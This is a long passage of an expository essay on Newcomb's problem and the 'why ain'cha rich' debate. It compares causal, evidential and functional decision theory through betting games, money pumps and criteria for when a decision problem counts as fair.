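Yudkowsky's answer to Joyce starts from the motto that "rational agents should WIN". Winning need not be selfish, since an agent who values other people's happiness wins by making them happy. Yudkowsky suggests finding out which agents tend to leave with the most money and using that to work out what is reasonable, rather than starting with an idea of the reasonable choice and then checking whether reasonable people end up with the money.

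The method fails if it is applied without limits. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* describes a demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone whose rational capacities exceed a minimal baseline. Doing well under this demon is not evidence of good reasoning. Yudkowsky rules out such cases by counting only rewards that depend on the choice itself, not on how the agent arrives at it.

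Yudkowsky applies the same restriction to Rachel. It would be fine for her to envy Irene's genes if the psychologist were paying for genes. But he argues that she envies only Irene's choice, and that an agent should never claim to be more rational than someone whose mere choices she envies. He advises her to "just do the act you envy". Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge of unfairness in a similar way. They say the problem punishes two-boxers, not rational agents, since an agent only has to "predictably take one box" to get the high payout.

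The cliff example comes from this essay, although Yudkowsky's cliff is an ordinary one where jumping is a mistake. He warns against saying that people who stay on top have an unfair advantage over people who jump, when their only advantage is that they don't jump. He says that anyone who argues this way has implicitly redefined winning as conforming to a particular way of thinking.

The predictor pays according to the choice he forecasts, so he isn't hostile to rational people as such, just as he wasn't in version B of the cliff. But Joyce has Rachel make a different complaint. She says that her box was empty, and an empty box is bad luck for anyone, whatever the predictor was responding to when he left it empty. On Yudkowsky's own cliff, by contrast, a jumper could have stayed on top and been as well off as everyone else, and CDT would have recommended staying.

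The word "predictably" also combines an act with a fact about the past. Rachel can take one box now, but whether the psychologist expected her to do so is a fact about yesterday. The psychologist almost certainly expected her to take both, and if that stays fixed, she gets nothing by taking only one, as Irene did. So a two-boxer will say that Rachel envies the forecast about Irene rather than Irene's act. A one-boxer will reply that the act and the forecast almost always go together, which brings back the disagreement over what to hold fixed.

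Even a one-boxer should be careful about inferring from the predictor's 99% accuracy that one-boxing was open to everyone. The figure supports that claim about a particular agent only if it holds for agents in her position, including those who have only just been persuaded to take one box. Suppose someone has planned for years to take both boxes but changes her mind while standing in front of them. If the predictor foresees changes of mind as well as he foresees everything else, she too will almost certainly find the million. But suppose that 1% of one-boxers are late converts like her and that he misses every one of them. He can still be right about 99% of one-boxers, while the late converts all get nothing. An agent who knew this, and knew that she was about to be a late convert, would have no evidential reason to take one box.

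Yudkowsky also raises the stakes by supposing that the agent's daughter is dying, that box A holds a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and that box B may hold one with a 95% chance. He asks whether the agent would still insist on being reasonable. In the discussion under *Why one-box?*, a forum post by someone undecided between the two sides, one commenter says that the two-boxer splits so many hairs that she is willing to let her daughter die. The poster replies that, on the two-boxer's view, the daughter dies because of what kind of agent her parent was when the predictor made his forecast, and the parent is still doing the most she can. The example seems unlikely to change a two-boxer's mind, since she also wants the child to live and thinks that taking both boxes can only help. It may show that people find the two-boxer's reasoning hard to stick to when something terrible is at stake.

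The same post explains what two-boxers mean by "unfair" by distinguishing between judging an agent and judging an act. Both sides can agree that agents who one-box win more, but they disagree about how much of the winnings to credit to the decision.

### What the argument from riches can prove

Arif Ahmed and Huw Price put the taunt into numbered steps in 2012, and Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, restates them with slight changes:

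1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see this.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. So CDT is committed to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box. A two-boxer can accept the averages and still dispute step 3, because "does better" has two meanings. It can mean that people who one-box foreseeably do better than people who two-box, which is true. It can also mean that a given agent will do better by one-boxing than she would by two-boxing, which is what the two sides were already arguing about.

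In *Richness and rationality*, the philosopher Adam Bales traces the deadlock to a condition that both sides could accept. Comparing two agents' winnings tells us something about their decisions only if their circumstances are the same except for the decisions themselves and whatever the decisions *make a difference to*. This rules out comparing Blue with Green. Whether it rules out comparing Irene with Rachel depends on what making a difference means. If it means causing, the comparison is unfair, because neither woman's decision caused the difference in what the boxes contained. If it means being evidence for, the comparison is fair, because each woman's decision is evidence of what her boxes contained. Someone who uses the one-boxers' riches against CDT must therefore have already given up the causal reading, and giving it up is more or less the same as rejecting CDT. Bales thinks that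 a matching argument *for* CDT fails in the same way. One can't establish the theory by pointing out that rational people care about what difference they make and then assuming that the difference is causal.

If Bales is right, the argument can't persuade a convinced two-boxer. It might still have some weight with someone who is undecided about what "making a difference" means and who finds it hard to believe that a rational choice could go so reliably with being poor. But Ahmed and Price's steps don't give her a further reason. They only show how much she would have to accept if she chose the causal reading.

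Weatherson also objects that arguments of this type prove too much. He says that for almost any two theories, there is a problem in which one does better on average and another in which the other does, and he constructs a signalling game in which followers of EDT end up poorer than followers of one version of CDT. In his view, average returns measure which theory it would have been best to adopt at the outset, and neither EDT nor CDT tells an agent to choose on that basis. He leaves open whether the argument is available to people who do think an agent should choose on that basis, such as followers of FDT. He seems right to treat them separately, because Yudkowsky and Soares are applying their own standard of rational choice when they appeal to average winnings, while a defender of EDT who makes the same appeal relies on a standard that her theory doesn't always meet.

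### A pension that makes two-boxers rich

Lewis thought that no one could turn Newcomb's problem around so that followers of EDT would foreseeably be the poor ones. Wolfgang Schwarz comes close in *Poor one-boxers*, a blog post from 2012. He imagines a person who cares only about how much money she can spend today, and not at all about yesterday or tomorrow. Every day goes as follows:

1. She receives a pension payment. It is $1,000 if she took both boxes yesterday and $100 if she took one.
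2. A psychologist studies her brain and forecasts her choice. He is right about 99% of the time.
3. She faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $10. The opaque one holds $100 if the psychologist expects her to take only that box, and otherwise nothing.
4. She takes one box or both, and spends the day's money.

By the time she chooses, she knows how large her pension payment was, so her choice neither affects it nor gives her evidence about it. She therefore faces only a small Newcomb problem. A follower of EDT values one box at 0.99 × $100 = $99 and both at $10 + 0.01 × $100 = $11, so she takes one. A follower of CDT takes both, for the extra $10.

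The follower of EDT therefore has $200 to spend on most days, and the follower of CDT has $1,010. On average they have $199 and $1,011. Now the two-boxers can ask the one-boxers why they aren't rich. Schwarz imagines the two-boxers boasting of the beautiful things they can buy while the one-boxers barely cover food and rent.

He thinks this would be unfair, which seems right. The two-boxers are rich because the scheme happens to pay an extra $900 the next day to anyone who took both boxes, not because they chose cleverly. They took both for the sake of $10. A different scheme could have paid the $900 to one-boxers. But he says two-boxers explain their own poverty the same way in the original problem, where one-boxers mostly choose between a full box and a full box plus a little extra. He suggests that anyone who accepts this explanation for the poor one-boxers should also accept it for the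 poor two-boxers.

A defender of EDT has an answer. In Gallow's dialogue, Erica says that two people are making the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. The rich and the poor in Schwarz's story have different evidence, because one group has seen a large payment arrive and the other a small one. Among people who have seen the same payment, one-boxers do better:

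| | Average for those who take one box | Average for those who take both |
|---|---|---|
| After a $100 pension payment | $199 | $111 |
| After a $1,000 pension payment | $1,099 | $1,011 |

One-boxers are poor overall because they are nearly always in the top row, while two-boxers are nearly always in the bottom row. In the original problem, nobody can sort people into these rows before they choose, because nobody has looked into the box.

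The answer is consistent, but it changes the one-boxer's claim. She now accepts that people can be reliably and foreseeably poorer because of circumstances their present choice doesn't affect, and that this doesn't count against the choice as long as they know about those circumstances. A two-boxer will ask why knowing about them matters. The agent can't control a pension payment that has already arrived or a box that the psychologist has already filled, though she has seen only the payment. The one-boxer can reasonably reply that a choice should depend on what the agent knows, but then she is relying on a principle about evidence, and the fact that one-boxers end up richer no longer supports her view by itself.

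Someone might also object that the case is unfair because two-boxing today *causes* a large payment tomorrow. If the agent cared about her income over her whole life, EDT and CDT would both tell her to take both boxes. One-boxers are poor only because of her peculiar indifference to tomorrow. Schwarz has another version without this feature. Infinitely many copies of the agent stand in a numbered line, and each cares only about her own money. If a copy takes both boxes, the next in line receives $1,000, and otherwise the next receives $100. A copy who takes both boxes never receives the resulting $1,000 herself, but one-boxers still end up with about $200 and two-boxers with about $1,010.

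The case is less awkward for followers of UDT. If such an agent assumes that yesterday's self, or her neighbour in the line, follows the same policy as she does, she can compare whole policies before any payment arrives. Always taking one box averages $199 and always taking both averages $1,011, so she takes both, although she would take only one in Nozick's original problem. She ends up among the rich in both problems, but here she has to ignore the fact that, once she has her pension payment, taking one box is associated with having an average of $88 more to spend that day.

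## Betting cases in which every agent has the same options

Two-boxers say that they end up poor only because the predictor offered them less. If so, a fair test would offer everyone the same options and see who ends up poorer. Several philosophers have designed betting games for this purpose. Followers of EDT seem to lose some of these games, while followers of CDT lose money on an offer that they could decline at no cost.

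### Betting on baseball

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, imagines an agent who bets on a long series of games between two baseball teams, the Yankees and the Red Sox. She knows that the Yankees win 90% of the games. Before each game she has to choose one of two bets:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Betting on the Yankees gains 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 on average, and betting on the Red Sox loses $0.70. So far, CDT and EDT both recommend the Yankees.

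Arntzenius then adds a perfect predictor, who knows how the agent will bet and which team will win. Just before she chooses, he tells her whether she will win her bet, without naming the winning team. If he tells an agent who follows EDT that she will win, she expects to gain $1 by betting on the Yankees and $2 by betting on the Red Sox. If he tells her that she will lose, she expects to lose $2 by betting on the Yankees and $1 by betting on the Red Sox. She therefore bets on the Red Sox whatever he says. But the Yankees win 90% of the games, so she wins $2 in 10% of them, loses $1 in the rest, and loses $0.70 a game on average.

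As Arntzenius describes her, a follower of CDT remains 90% confident that the Yankees will win after hearing the announcement, because her bet doesn't affect the game. She therefore bets on them every time and gains $0.70 a game.

Arntzenius shows that a bettor can make a similar mistake without a predictor. She might divide the possibilities into "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet" and notice that the Red Sox bet is $1 better in both. This reasoning is bad because it ignores that 90% of bets on the Yankees win and only 10% of bets on the Red Sox do. EDT normally avoids the mistake by using the probability of winning given each bet. But once the predictor has told her that she will win, that probability is 100% for both bets, so her calculation no longer takes into account that bets on the Yankees win more often.

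Nobody in this game seems able to make the two-boxers' complaint, because everyone can make the same bets on the same games and the predictor has no influence on who wins.

### Does the announcement change the comparison?

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, raise two objections. One is that Arntzenius calculates the average return over the wrong population of acts. If we group the bets by what the bettor had just heard, betting on the Red Sox does better in both groups:

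| Announcement | Bets on the Yankees | Bets on the Red Sox |
|---|---|---|
| "You will win" | +$1 | +$2 |
| "You will lose" | −$2 | −$1 |

The Red Sox bettor loses overall because she hears bad news before nine games in ten, while the Yankees bettor hears it before only one in ten. Defenders of EDT can answer Schwarz's pension case the same way.

Wells rejects EDT but accepts this objection. Before the announcement, the agent expects bets on the Red Sox to do worse, but EDT doesn't yet recommend them. After the announcement, EDT recommends them, but by then she expects them to do better. Arntzenius's conclusion seems to follow only if we adopt both points of view at once.

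Ahmed and Price's other objection is that the example is subtly incoherent. They rely on the philosopher Michael Dummett's discussion of when a belief in backward causation is coherent. A CDT follower certainly has some difficulty keeping her beliefs consistent in this game. Once she hears that she will lose, she knows that the Yankees will win only if she bets against them. So her confidence that the Yankees will win should equal her confidence that she will bet on the Red Sox. If she is still 90% sure that the Yankees will win, she should also be 90% sure that she will bet on the Red Sox, although CDT recommends the opposite. Some agents can't play the game at all. Suppose someone plans to bet on the Yankees if she hears that she will win and on the Red Sox if she hears that she will lose. Whenever the Red Sox are going to win, either prediction would be false once she heard it.

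Arntzenius assumes in a footnote that the CDT follower has no beliefs about which bet she will make. Wells works out what happens without this assumption. CDT recommends the Yankees only if she is more than two-thirds sure that they will win. If she has heard that she will lose, and expects to bet on the Yankees, she should conclude that the Yankees will probably lose, and CDT then recommends the Red Sox. If she instead expects to bet on the Red Sox, CDT recommends the Yankees. A CDT follower who can foresee her own choices therefore can't count on gaining $0.70 a game. Wells also considers a version in which the agent can pay a small fee before the series to silence the predictor. He finds that CDT and EDT followers would both pay the fee and then do equally well.

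### Wells's coin toss

Wells wanted a game in which CDT gives stable advice and nobody starts with an advantage. He thinks riches are evidence of good choices when opportunities are equal. In his simplest example, a distributor tosses a fair coin and puts a $6,000 cheque in a box if it lands heads or a $4,000 invoice if it lands tails. Anyone can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. Every month, Watson takes it for free and Dudley buys it. Watson gains $1,000 on average, while Dudley loses $2,000. Unequal opportunities don't explain the difference, because Dudley gets the cheque as often as Watson does.

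Wells says that agents have an equal opportunity if their winnings don't reflect systematic differences in the *circumstances* in which they chose. A circumstance, a notion he takes from Lewis, is a complete account of how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. By this standard, one-boxers and two-boxers don't have an equal opportunity in Newcomb's problem, but everyone does in the coin toss.

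To separate EDT from CDT, Wells adds a predictor and a light:

1. The distributor tosses the coin and fills the box as before.
2. The predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy the box.
3. If the box holds the cheque and he expects her to take it for free, he turns the light on. If it holds the invoice and he expects her to buy it, he turns the light off. In the other two cases, he tosses a fair coin to decide.
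4. The agent either looks at the light or pays $2,000 to choose without looking.
5. She either takes the box for free or buys it for $3,000.

A follower of CDT never buys the box, since paying for it doesn't change what is inside. For a follower of EDT, it depends on what she has seen. If the predictor is perfect, she assigns these expected values:

| What she has seen | Buying the box | Taking it for free |
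|---|---|---|
| The light is on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| The light is off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| Nothing | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the light is on. If she buys the box, the predictor expected her to, and he would have turned the light on only if the box held the cheque. So, given that she buys, she is certain to get $3,000. If she takes the box for free, the predictor expected that, and he would have turned the light on every time the box held the cheque and half the time when it held the invoice. The probability of the cheque is then 2/3, and her expected payoff is 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000 = $2,667.

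If the light is off, buying leaves a 1/3 chance of the cheque, while taking the box for free is conclusive evidence that it holds the invoice, so buying is again $333 better.

Buying is better whichever way the light turns out, yet $3,000 worse for someone who hasn't looked, because the light is on for only a quarter of buyers but for three quarters of the people who take the box for free. Buyers average 1/4 × $3,000 − 3/4 × $3,667 = −$2,000, and the others average 3/4 × $2,667 − 1/4 × $4,000 = $1,000. The baseball bets have the same structure, with the announcement in place of the light.

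The example works only if the predictor is very accurate. Wells shows that EDT still recommends buying after either light if the predictor is 99% accurate, though the advantage shrinks to about $200. With these sums of money, EDT's recommendation changes if the predictor's accuracy is below about 96.8%.

Wells calls his EDT follower Eva and his CDT follower Casey, and assumes each can foresee what she would do after looking. Eva knows she would buy the box, so she expects to lose $2,000 if she looks. If she pays the fee, she will take the box for free and lose only $1,000 on average, so she pays. Casey would take the box for free whatever she saw, so she doesn't pay the fee and gains $1,000 on average. Both women get the cheque half the time, but Eva ends up $2,000 poorer per game. Grouping people by what they have seen doesn't defend Eva, because she pays the fee before either woman has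 looked at the light.

Wells's game doesn't contradict Lewis's proof that no predictor can reliably reward whichever choice is irrational by EDT's standards, because no agent in the game gets a better box because of how they are disposed to choose.

### Paying not to know

Philosophers already knew that followers of EDT will sometimes pay to avoid free information. Wells discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. An EDT follower knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, so looking is evidence that the box is empty. With a 90% accurate predictor, her expected payoff is $900,000 if she chooses without looking and $101,000 if she looks, so she would pay up to $799,000 not to look. If the fee is smaller than that, she still does better on average than a CDT follower, so two-boxers cannot use this case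 to answer the taunt.

Arntzenius gives a reason to think that avoiding information in this way is irrational even when it pays. Suppose an agent has a friend with the same beliefs and values, who then learns something more. He can't tell her what he has learned, but he can tell her what to do. Surely she should follow his advice. Her future self, after looking, would be in the same position as this friend, so Eva is paying $2,000 to avoid being guided by someone who knows more than she does.

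Eva would do as well as Casey if she could bind herself to look at the light and still take the box for free. Some philosophers think this excuses EDT, because a theory isn't at fault if it leads to strange results only for agents who can't bind themselves. Wells answers that Casey can't bind herself either, so the inability to bind can't be why Eva does worse. He would excuse a theory only if no rival theory could avoid the same bad result without binding.

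Arif Ahmed replied to Wells in the same journal, *Mind*. In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere*, he makes three claims:

- Wells hasn't presented a decision problem in which followers of EDT end up poorer despite having the same opportunities.
- The example can yield four different decision problems. In each, followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT, although they typically have better opportunities too.
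- There is another case in which followers of CDT have the same opportunities as followers of EDT and end up poorer.

The first claim has some support if we apply Wells's definition at the moment when the two women decide about the fee. If Eva looks, she will go on to buy the box, and if Casey looks, she will take it for free. Eva is therefore choosing between average losses of $1,000 and $2,000, while Casey is choosing between an average loss of $1,000 and an average gain of $1,000. Each takes the better of her two options. If a circumstance includes everything that depends causally on looking, Eva and Casey are in different circumstances, and Eva's are worse.

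Wells could answer that Eva's circumstances are worse only because she follows EDT, and that one piece of bad advice doesn't excuse another. That seems reasonable if we are judging EDT as a guide to the whole game. But paying the fee is still Eva's best choice given what she would do later, so Wells hasn't shown that paying it was a mistake.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think paying to avoid information is less troubling when it prevents a later choice that the agent now considers bad. Their own example involves no such choice. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture their captive, John, if it lands tails. Before John learns the result, a light flashes in each of two rounds. It is green 90% of the time after heads and red 90% of the time after tails. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make the light red in any later round. His captors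 erase his memory after each choice, and he is certain that he always chooses the same way when he sees red.

John now sees a red light. If he doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that the coin landed tails. If he does pay, the lights could be red both times, which would still mean a 90% chance of tails because he rigged the second one, or green and then red, which would mean a 50% chance. Since he doesn't know which round he is in, his confidence in tails if he pays is somewhere between 50% and 90%, and EDT recommends paying for the better news. But the payment doesn't affect the coin. People who pay are tortured just as often as people who don't, and they are a dollar or two poorer. CDT and FDT both recommend keeping the money.

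Unlike Wells's game, this case has no later choice that a defender of EDT could blame. Its weak point is the 90% figure, because, as Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge, philosophers disagree about what someone should believe when he doesn't know which round he is in. On one view, the Relevance Limiting Thesis, paying doesn't reduce John's probability of torture, so EDT doesn't recommend paying.

### Two boxes that a CDT follower buys at a loss

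Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) use the argument against CDT in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Before making the offer, the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to buy. Whichever box the buyer chooses, there is a 75% chance that the seller predicted that choice.

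Let $p_1$ be the buyer's probability that the seller expected her to buy the first box, and $p_2$ her probability that the seller expected her to buy the second. Before she chooses, the expected contents of the two boxes add up to

$$3(1 - p_1) + 3(1 - p_2) = 6 - 3(p_1 + p_2) \geq 3$$

because $p_1 + p_2$ can't be more than 1. So at least one box has expected contents of $1.50 or more. A follower of CDT knows that buying a box won't change what is in it. She therefore expects to gain at least $0.50 from buying the better box and nothing from declining, and she buys.

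But whichever box she buys, there is a 75% chance that it is empty. Her average result is

$$0.25 \times 3 - 1 = -0.25$$

so she loses 25 cents. A follower of EDT uses this second calculation and declines. A follower of FDT also declines, provided that the seller's forecast comes from modelling her reasoning. The offer is less exotic than Newcomb's problem, because 75% accuracy is modest and the situation resembles playing rock-paper-scissors for money against someone who is good at anticipating one's moves.

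Here is what the buyer gains or loses, given the seller's forecast:

| The seller expected her to buy | She buys the first box | She buys the second box | She declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first box | −$1 | +$2 | $0 |
| The second box | +$2 | −$1 | $0 |
| Neither | +$2 | +$2 | $0 |

A CDT follower would find it hard to call the offer unfair. Like the closed account in the cliff case, the offer is decision-determined, because the seller responds only to the act she expects the agent to choose.

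The complaint about opportunities doesn't help her much either. People who decline usually have better boxes in front of them, because a seller who expects them to decline fills both boxes, so the opportunities aren't equal by Wells's definition. But people who decline take none of that money, so the fuller boxes can't explain why they do better than the buyers. They do better because they keep their dollar, and every buyer could have done the same, whatever the seller had forecast.

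The buyer also cannot say, as Rachel could in Joyce's dialogue, that she would have been poorer if she had chosen differently. Three times out of four, she would have been a dollar richer if she had declined, and on average declining would have saved her 25 cents. Two-boxers themselves recommend this comparison, because it holds the contents of the boxes fixed.

She might say that she was right to buy a box but chose the wrong one. If the seller, when wrong, always expects her to buy the other box, she would have averaged 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25 by switching. But this is true whichever box she buys, so once she has decided on one, she has reason to wish she had decided on the other, as with the black and white doors in Gallow's dialogue.

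Arntzenius considers this kind of instability a problem for CDT. He proposes that an agent should keep adjusting her confidence in what she will do until her expectations give her no reason to adjust it further. Under this proposal, the buyer would still take the offer, because if she thinks she is equally likely to buy either box, she expects each to hold $1.50, and buying seems 50 cents better than declining. She would gain 50 cents on average if she could choose a box at random in a way the seller couldn't foresee, but then the seller wouldn't be right about her 75% of the time.

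Oesterheld and Conitzer also extend the offer into a diachronic Dutch book, a series of deals made at different times that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. A CDT follower who expects to face the offer tomorrow, and knows that she will buy a box but not which one, expects to lose 25 cents. She would therefore pay up to that much today to avoid the offer. She is then in much the same position as Eva, who pays to prevent her own later choice. By Wells's standard, we can excuse CDT only if no other theory avoids the loss without binding, but EDT avoids it by declining the offer.

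### Can "the same opportunities" be neutral?

The philosophers in this debate disagree about which agents we should compare. In *Why ain'cha rich? (EDC, ch.7, part 1)*, a blog post about Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Schwarz describes three ways to decide whether two people face the same choice:

- Ahmed says they do if they have the same information when they choose. One-boxers then do better in Newcomb's problem, and followers of EDT do better in the baseball game.
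- Schwarz says they do only if all the relevant facts outside their control are the same, including the contents of the boxes. On this basis, two-boxers do better in Newcomb's problem.
- Followers of FDT treat even people who see a full box and people who see an empty one as facing the same kind of situation. People who leave the visible thousand dollars behind then come out ahead.

Schwarz admits he can't justify his own way of grouping people without begging the question, but he thinks Ahmed and defenders of FDT can't either. Ahmed says what matters is what an agent can foresee from her own evidence. Schwarz replies that measuring this with the agent's conditional probabilities at the time of choice assumes EDT. His own standard assumes CDT in the same way if "control" means causal influence.

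Ahmed's *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* tests the two-boxer's defence against a well-known example about free will. In a Frankfurt case, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a watcher wants Jones to make a certain choice and would interfere if he foresaw that Jones was going to choose differently. Jones makes that choice, so the watcher never interferes. Advocates of these cases usually say that Jones had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this can't also say that two-boxers had no opportunity to win the million.

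Both judgements depend on whether the forecast changes when we imagine a different choice. The watcher foresaw that Jones would do what the watcher wanted. If we hold that forecast fixed, nothing would have stopped Jones from choosing differently. Jones lacks the opportunity to choose differently only if the forecast would have changed along with his choice, but if we say the same about Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer who had taken one box would have found the million. A two-boxer can keep her defence by insisting that Jones did have the opportunity. People's judgements about Frankfurt cases therefore count somewhat against her defence, but they don't give us a definition that both sides have to accept.

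A less ambitious test is possible when an option has the same payoff whatever anyone has forecast, because defenders of CDT and EDT then agree about what an agent could have got by taking it. Declining the seller's boxes is such an option, so a buyer's average loss counts against her decision whichever of the two accounts of opportunity we accept. In the baseball game, neither bet has a guaranteed payoff, and the two sides disagree about whether to compare all the bets or only those that follow the same announcement. In Wells's game, both sides agree that Eva would average $1,000 if she looked at the light and took the box for free, but they disagree about whether someone who knew she would buy the box after looking had that option.

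A follower of UDT avoids these losses by choosing a policy before she hears an announcement or sees a light. She bets on the Yankees, takes Wells's box without paying the fee, and declines the seller's offer. She averages $0.70, $1,000 and $0 respectively, and no other available policy does better in any of the three games. But someone who thinks we should judge each act by what the agent knows at the time could accept all three figures and still say that, after hearing "you will lose", she should have bet on the Red Sox.

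## Scenarios that penalise a named decision procedure

It is easy to write a scenario whose rules mention a decision theory, which the rules of the betting games never do. Hardly anyone thinks the results of such a scenario tell us how to choose. In a very simple example from jaek's *Thoughts from a Two Boxer* (2019), an overseer gives $10 to every follower of CDT and nothing to anyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the reverse, a scenario that fines agents for using CDT. They grant that FDT's better results in that scenario are no reason to prefer FDT for making decisions.

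Both sides agree that some scenarios are rigged, but they still need a test that identifies these without excusing every agent who loses money by choosing badly.

### Rewarding the alphabet

Picking the alphabetically first option is the winning rule if a predictor rewards all and only the agents who follow it. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, describes a harsher version. Box A holds $1,000 and box B holds $2,000. A superintelligence will kill the agent's three-year-old daughter unless the agent chooses between the boxes alphabetically. Taking box A to save the child doesn't count, because the superintelligence monitors the agent's thoughts and requires a choice made without considering the consequences. Yudkowsky thinks a human might well be unable to do this. A program that could rewrite its own source code could make itself choose alphabetically in this one case, and he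 thinks it should.

This example matters to him because he criticises CDT on the grounds that its followers would want to replace it before facing Newcomb's problem. He calls a procedure *reflectively inconsistent* if an agent who uses it wishes she used another. But the alphabetical box makes any agent who cares about consequences wish for another procedure, and he doesn't think that counts against caring about consequences, so he has to explain why Newcomb's problem is different.

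The same trick works against any procedure Q. Before the choice, a predictor examines each agent, leaves the opaque box empty if she follows Q, and puts a million dollars in it if she doesn't. Every agent then takes both boxes, including followers of FDT, because the contents of the opaque box don't depend on the choice. Followers of Q leave with $1,000 and everyone else leaves with $1,001,000. So no procedure can do best in every scenario, which Yudkowsky and Soares accept.

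We can't judge a decision procedure by its results in other scenarios without knowing which of those scenarios are fair. This is a problem for those who dismiss the alphabetical rule's winnings because the rule does badly in most other scenarios.

### Paying for decisions and nothing else

Yudkowsky observes that decision theorists label the rows of a payoff table with acts. He says there would be an outcry if someone defended a theory using a table whose rows were labelled with theories. He proposes that a fair test be decision-determined, meaning that the same decision gets the same payoff.

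We can write this as a condition on a problem $P$. Let $A$ and $B$ be any two decision procedures, let $A(P)$ be the choice that $A$ returns in $P$, and let $u_P(A)$ be the payoff that an agent using $A$ receives. Then

$$A(P) = B(P) \;\Rightarrow\; u_P(A) = u_P(B).$$

If the agent chooses at several points, $A(P)$ covers all of those choices. If the payoff depends partly on chance, the two agents must have the same probability of each payoff. When the condition holds, a single table assigns a payoff to each choice for every agent. Such problems are also called *extensional*, a term from logic for whatever depends only on a procedure's outputs and not on its inner workings.

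jaek's overseer fails the test, since two agents who both stand still and hold out a hand get different sums. Newcomb's problem passes if the predictor forecasts every kind of agent equally well. Strictly speaking, Nozick's original version fails. Yudkowsky notes that according to a footnote in Nozick's paper, the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone he expects to decide by tossing a coin. He sets the footnote aside by assuming that the agent has no coin or that the predictor can forecast the toss.

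Records of past results can't show that a problem meets the condition. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, people choose between two vaccines, and how long they are ill depends on their genes:

| | Vaccine A | Vaccine B |
|---|---|---|
| First genotype | Ill for a week | Ill for a month |
| Second genotype | Ill for a week | Ill for a day |

Suppose that everyone who has ever taken vaccine B happened to have the first genotype. Everyone on record who made the same choice then had the same result, even though the result also depends on genotype. If two people who know all this take vaccine A and are ill for equally long, the choice is foolish for the one with the second genotype and sensible for the one with the first.

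Yudkowsky therefore applies the condition to the mechanism that produces the payoffs. At each step, the mechanism may depend on what the agent does at some decision she actually faces in the scenario, past or future, but not on her genes, name, age or theory. The condition also rules out payoffs that depend on what she would do in some other scenario.

A stricter standard would let the mechanism refer only to acts that the agent has already performed. Yudkowsky calls problems that meet this standard *action-determined*. On the cliff, payment on landing is action-determined, while the closed account is decision-determined but not action-determined. He says that no agent can do better than a follower of CDT on action-determined problems, and that this is the class CDT is suited to.

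Yudkowsky then imagines an agent called Gloria who is suited to the wider class of decision-determined problems. She knows the payoff that goes with each choice in any such problem and makes the choice with the highest payoff, so by construction no other agent can beat her on these problems. A different agent therefore does best under each standard of fairness, and choosing a standard nearly settles the choice of decision theory. Yudkowsky claims to have shown only that a follower of CDT who faced such problems would wish to be Gloria, not that Gloria is rational or that CDT is irrational.

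### Is it fair to respond to a forecast?

Yudkowsky devotes a chapter to an objection to the wider standard. According to the objection, the purpose of deciding is to compare the effects of different acts and bring about a good one. A predictor who rewards people for what he expects them to decide gives the process of deciding another effect, unrelated to that purpose. On this view, the reward is like paying people to believe that the sky is green.

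Yudkowsky replies that other people respond to forecasts of our behaviour all the time. A driver who finds a stranger stranded in the desert may wonder whether the stranger will keep a promise to pay for the ride. She wants to be paid for her petrol, not to punish rationality. She doesn't have to be a good judge of character either. If the way others treat us depends even very slightly on forecasts of what we will do, he says, CDT's expected values are slightly wrong.

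The size of the error still matters, as with the accuracy threshold in the cliff case. A tiny dependence changes an agent's choice only if her options are nearly equal in value or if she is choosing an amount, such as how much to invest.

A defender of CDT could say that people mostly base their forecasts on reputation, which CDT can take into account because keeping a promise today causes others to trust the agent tomorrow. Yudkowsky answers with a series of five Newcomb problems. A follower of CDT might hope to take one box in each of the first four rounds, so that the predictor fills the opaque box in the fifth, and then take both. But a predictor who understands her will expect her to take both boxes in the fifth round whatever she did before, and will leave the opaque box empty. She then has no reason to take one box in the fourth round, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier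 round. Reputation therefore helps her only if the predictor bases its forecast on her past choices and not on her reasoning.

Yudkowsky concedes that forecasts in real life are seldom purely decision-determined. Some people blush more easily than others, and some sincerely believe promises that they will later break. The driver may therefore treat two people differently even though both would pay. Yudkowsky calls such problems *decision-contaminated*. He has shown that a theory of choice should address forecasts, but his reply is limited because the forecasts people actually make often fail his own test of fairness.

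The later paper by Yudkowsky and Soares keeps the same basic idea and adds a requirement about the agent's beliefs. Informally, they call a problem *fair* if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. The addition is reasonable, because an agent who is wrong about the rules may lose money through ignorance even if she reasons perfectly well. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, and that the claim depends on whether someone can make the notion of fairness precise.

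### A game that Fiona always loses

A footnote in the same paper gives a reason for doubt. Yudkowsky and Soares use the name Fiona for an agent that follows FDT and Carl for one that follows CDT. In the footnote, someone has a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. Suppose, for example, that there are two buttons, that the copy presses the left one, and that anyone who presses a different button from the copy wins $100.

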